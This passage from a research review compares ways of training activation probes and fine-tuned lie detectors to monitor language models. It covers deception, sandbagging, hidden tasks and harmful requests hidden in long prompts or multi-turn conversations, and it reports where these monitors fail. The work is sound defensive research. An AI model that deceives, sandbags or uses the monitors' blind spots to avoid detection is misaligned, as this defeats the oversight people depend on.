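| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

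Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive, not the content of a statement. The design of the training data also makes the facts unimportant. The instructions define the label, but each fact appears once with each label, so the facts can't predict it and swapping one set of facts for another changes little.

The percentages also depend on how widely each choice varied. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 instruction pairs, including seven that contrast harmless behaviours such as joking, but they tried only three layers on Gemma, and every set of facts consisted of short statements. In the experiments on negation, moving from an early layer to a middle one was enough to turn a reversed ranking into a good one. With a wider range of layers, the choice of layer could have accounted for a much larger share.

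### Probes for single types of deception

Sixteen of the instruction pairs each describe one type of deception, such as evasion, forgery or concealment. On each of ten target datasets, at least one probe trained on such a pair did better than the probe with standard instructions, with gains in AUROC from 0.001 to 0.323. The largest gain was on a dataset in which the model contradicts facts it knows when given a reason to lie. The standard probe tended to score these lies as less deceptive than honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.374, while a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. On sandbagging, a concealment probe raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657.

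These gains depend on using the target labels to choose the probe, so Natarajan and colleagues also tested whether knowing the type in advance is enough to choose a good one. They generated a dataset for each type and tried every probe on it. The probe matching the dataset's type beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked in the top three on eight. If the 16 probes were ranked at random, the matching probe would be in the top three on three datasets on average.

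Matching therefore helps, but not reliably. One reason may be that the 16 probes represent far fewer than 16 distinct directions. For example, the scores of the evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick and white lie probes had an average correlation of 0.85. Even the best-matched probes scored far below what the activations allow, since probes trained directly on the target data reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

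In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully admits that the company knew about software problems before two crashes. The standard probe flagged this as deceptive, perhaps because the truthful answer went against the role. A probe trained on overt lies classified it as honest. A developer choosing an instruction pair is therefore partly deciding whether the monitor should flag answers like this one.

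### Does the model need to have written the lies?

The factual statements in these experiments are off-policy data, meaning the model being probed didn't write them. On-policy data are replies the model generated itself. Off-policy data take less work to collect, because the same labelled texts can be used with any model, but the activations may reflect how a model processes a lie rather than how it produces one.

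In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether on-policy data lead to better transfer. They asked models questions neutrally, then again with some pressure or incentive to answer falsely, and looked for contradictions between the answers. This gave about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half.

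On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others, it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. Neither training on a mixture of datasets nor making more passes through the data improved transfer. Detectors transferred mainly between settings that looked alike. For example, a detector trained on false denials of ability in one task also worked on deliberate mistakes in chess, but detectors trained on factual lies failed on roleplaying.

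These detectors are fine-tuned, which changes the model's weights and so its activations, so they aren't probes. Hopkins and colleagues note that methods based on internal representations might do better. The study's labels were also uncertain, since a review by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them.

*Telling FIBS* had more success with almost entirely off-policy data. Its training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and for most of the models it studied, none of the text came from the model itself. The probes still transferred to answers that models developed in China generated in response to politically sensitive questions. On every model except the smallest, all four probe designs, including one that averages linear probes from several layers, separated truthful answers from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

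Probes can therefore transfer well without on-policy training data, and the fine-tuning results suggest that on-policy data don't guarantee good transfer. The two studies can't show which kind of data is better, because they differ in too many other ways. Hopkins and colleagues trained each detector on about 5,000 examples, while *Telling FIBS* used up to 153,000 for its probes. *Telling FIBS* also estimates that fewer than 1% of its labels are wrong. A direct test would train two probes on the same questions and labels, one with the model's own replies and one with another model's.

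The number of examples seems to matter even when the mix of sources stays the same. In *Telling FIBS*, probes trained to detect agents pursuing hidden tasks were still improving at 153,000 examples, and the smaller training sets drew equally on all 28 sources.

Real examples of a model misbehaving will usually be scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this problem on spam and honesty detection. With one to ten positive examples, training on many negatives worked better on average than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Adding positive examples generated by a language model could help about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probe worse.

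### Long prompts and long conversations

Kramár and colleagues compared the effects of changing the training data and changing the probe on Google's Gemini models. They trained probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which a harmful request appears before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code.

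An attention probe learns to give each token an attention score by applying a small neural network to its activation, then weights the token by the exponential of that score. Suppose a prompt contains 100 harmful tokens, and their scores are all higher than those of the other tokens by the same fixed amount. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the harmful ones get half of the total weight when that difference is 2.2. If it has 900,000 tokens, the difference must be 9.1. Training on short prompts does little to make the probe learn such a large difference.

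Kramár and colleagues tried two solutions. One was to add long prompts to the training data. The other was to average the token scores within windows of ten tokens and take the highest average, so that a long prompt no longer dilutes the result. They also used AlphaEvolve, an automated system for improving programs, to search for new designs.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless conversations flagged |
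| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, long prompts added | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Attention within windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% |

On long prompts, either adding long training data or changing the probe's design was enough. Adding the data worked slightly better but made training 22 times as expensive, mainly because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. Changing the design can cause false positives, because a probe that takes a maximum has more chances to find a high score in a longer text. One such design caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

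Multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and become harmful over several turns, remained difficult to detect even though the training data included multi-turn conversations. Every probe in the table missed at least a quarter of these attacks. Differences in the last column are less reliable because its percentages are all consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable design and varied training data. Their results support this for the full range of tests, since no probe was best on all of them. But they didn't train a probe without multi-turn data, so it is unclear how much that data helped.

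### Data compared with stopping, penalties and features

None of the studies cited here varies the training data, stopping time, penalty and feature set in one experiment and tests the resulting probes on the same target. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* compared two sets of training data but chose the penalty by cross-validation on the training data alone, so it doesn't show whether a stronger penalty could have replaced the styled replies.

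Kramár and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through the data and saw at most mild overfitting on validation data. This suggests that stopping earlier would have helped little on those data, but it doesn't show what would have happened on long prompts. Hopkins and colleagues varied both the data mixture and the length of training, and neither change closed the gap, but they studied fine-tuned models.

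A fair comparison would also give each method the same information. The greedy search for principal components used labelled target data, while the style experiment used no examples of the unseen styles but relied on knowing that style might change. Researchers could take the same 50 labelled examples that resemble the target and compare adding them to the training set with using them to choose a penalty, a stopping time or a set of components. They could then test the resulting probes on separate target data.

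It should also test the options in combination, because the training data affect how much the other choices matter. For instance, when the examples come in matched pairs, the stopping time affects only how the probe uses the remaining features.
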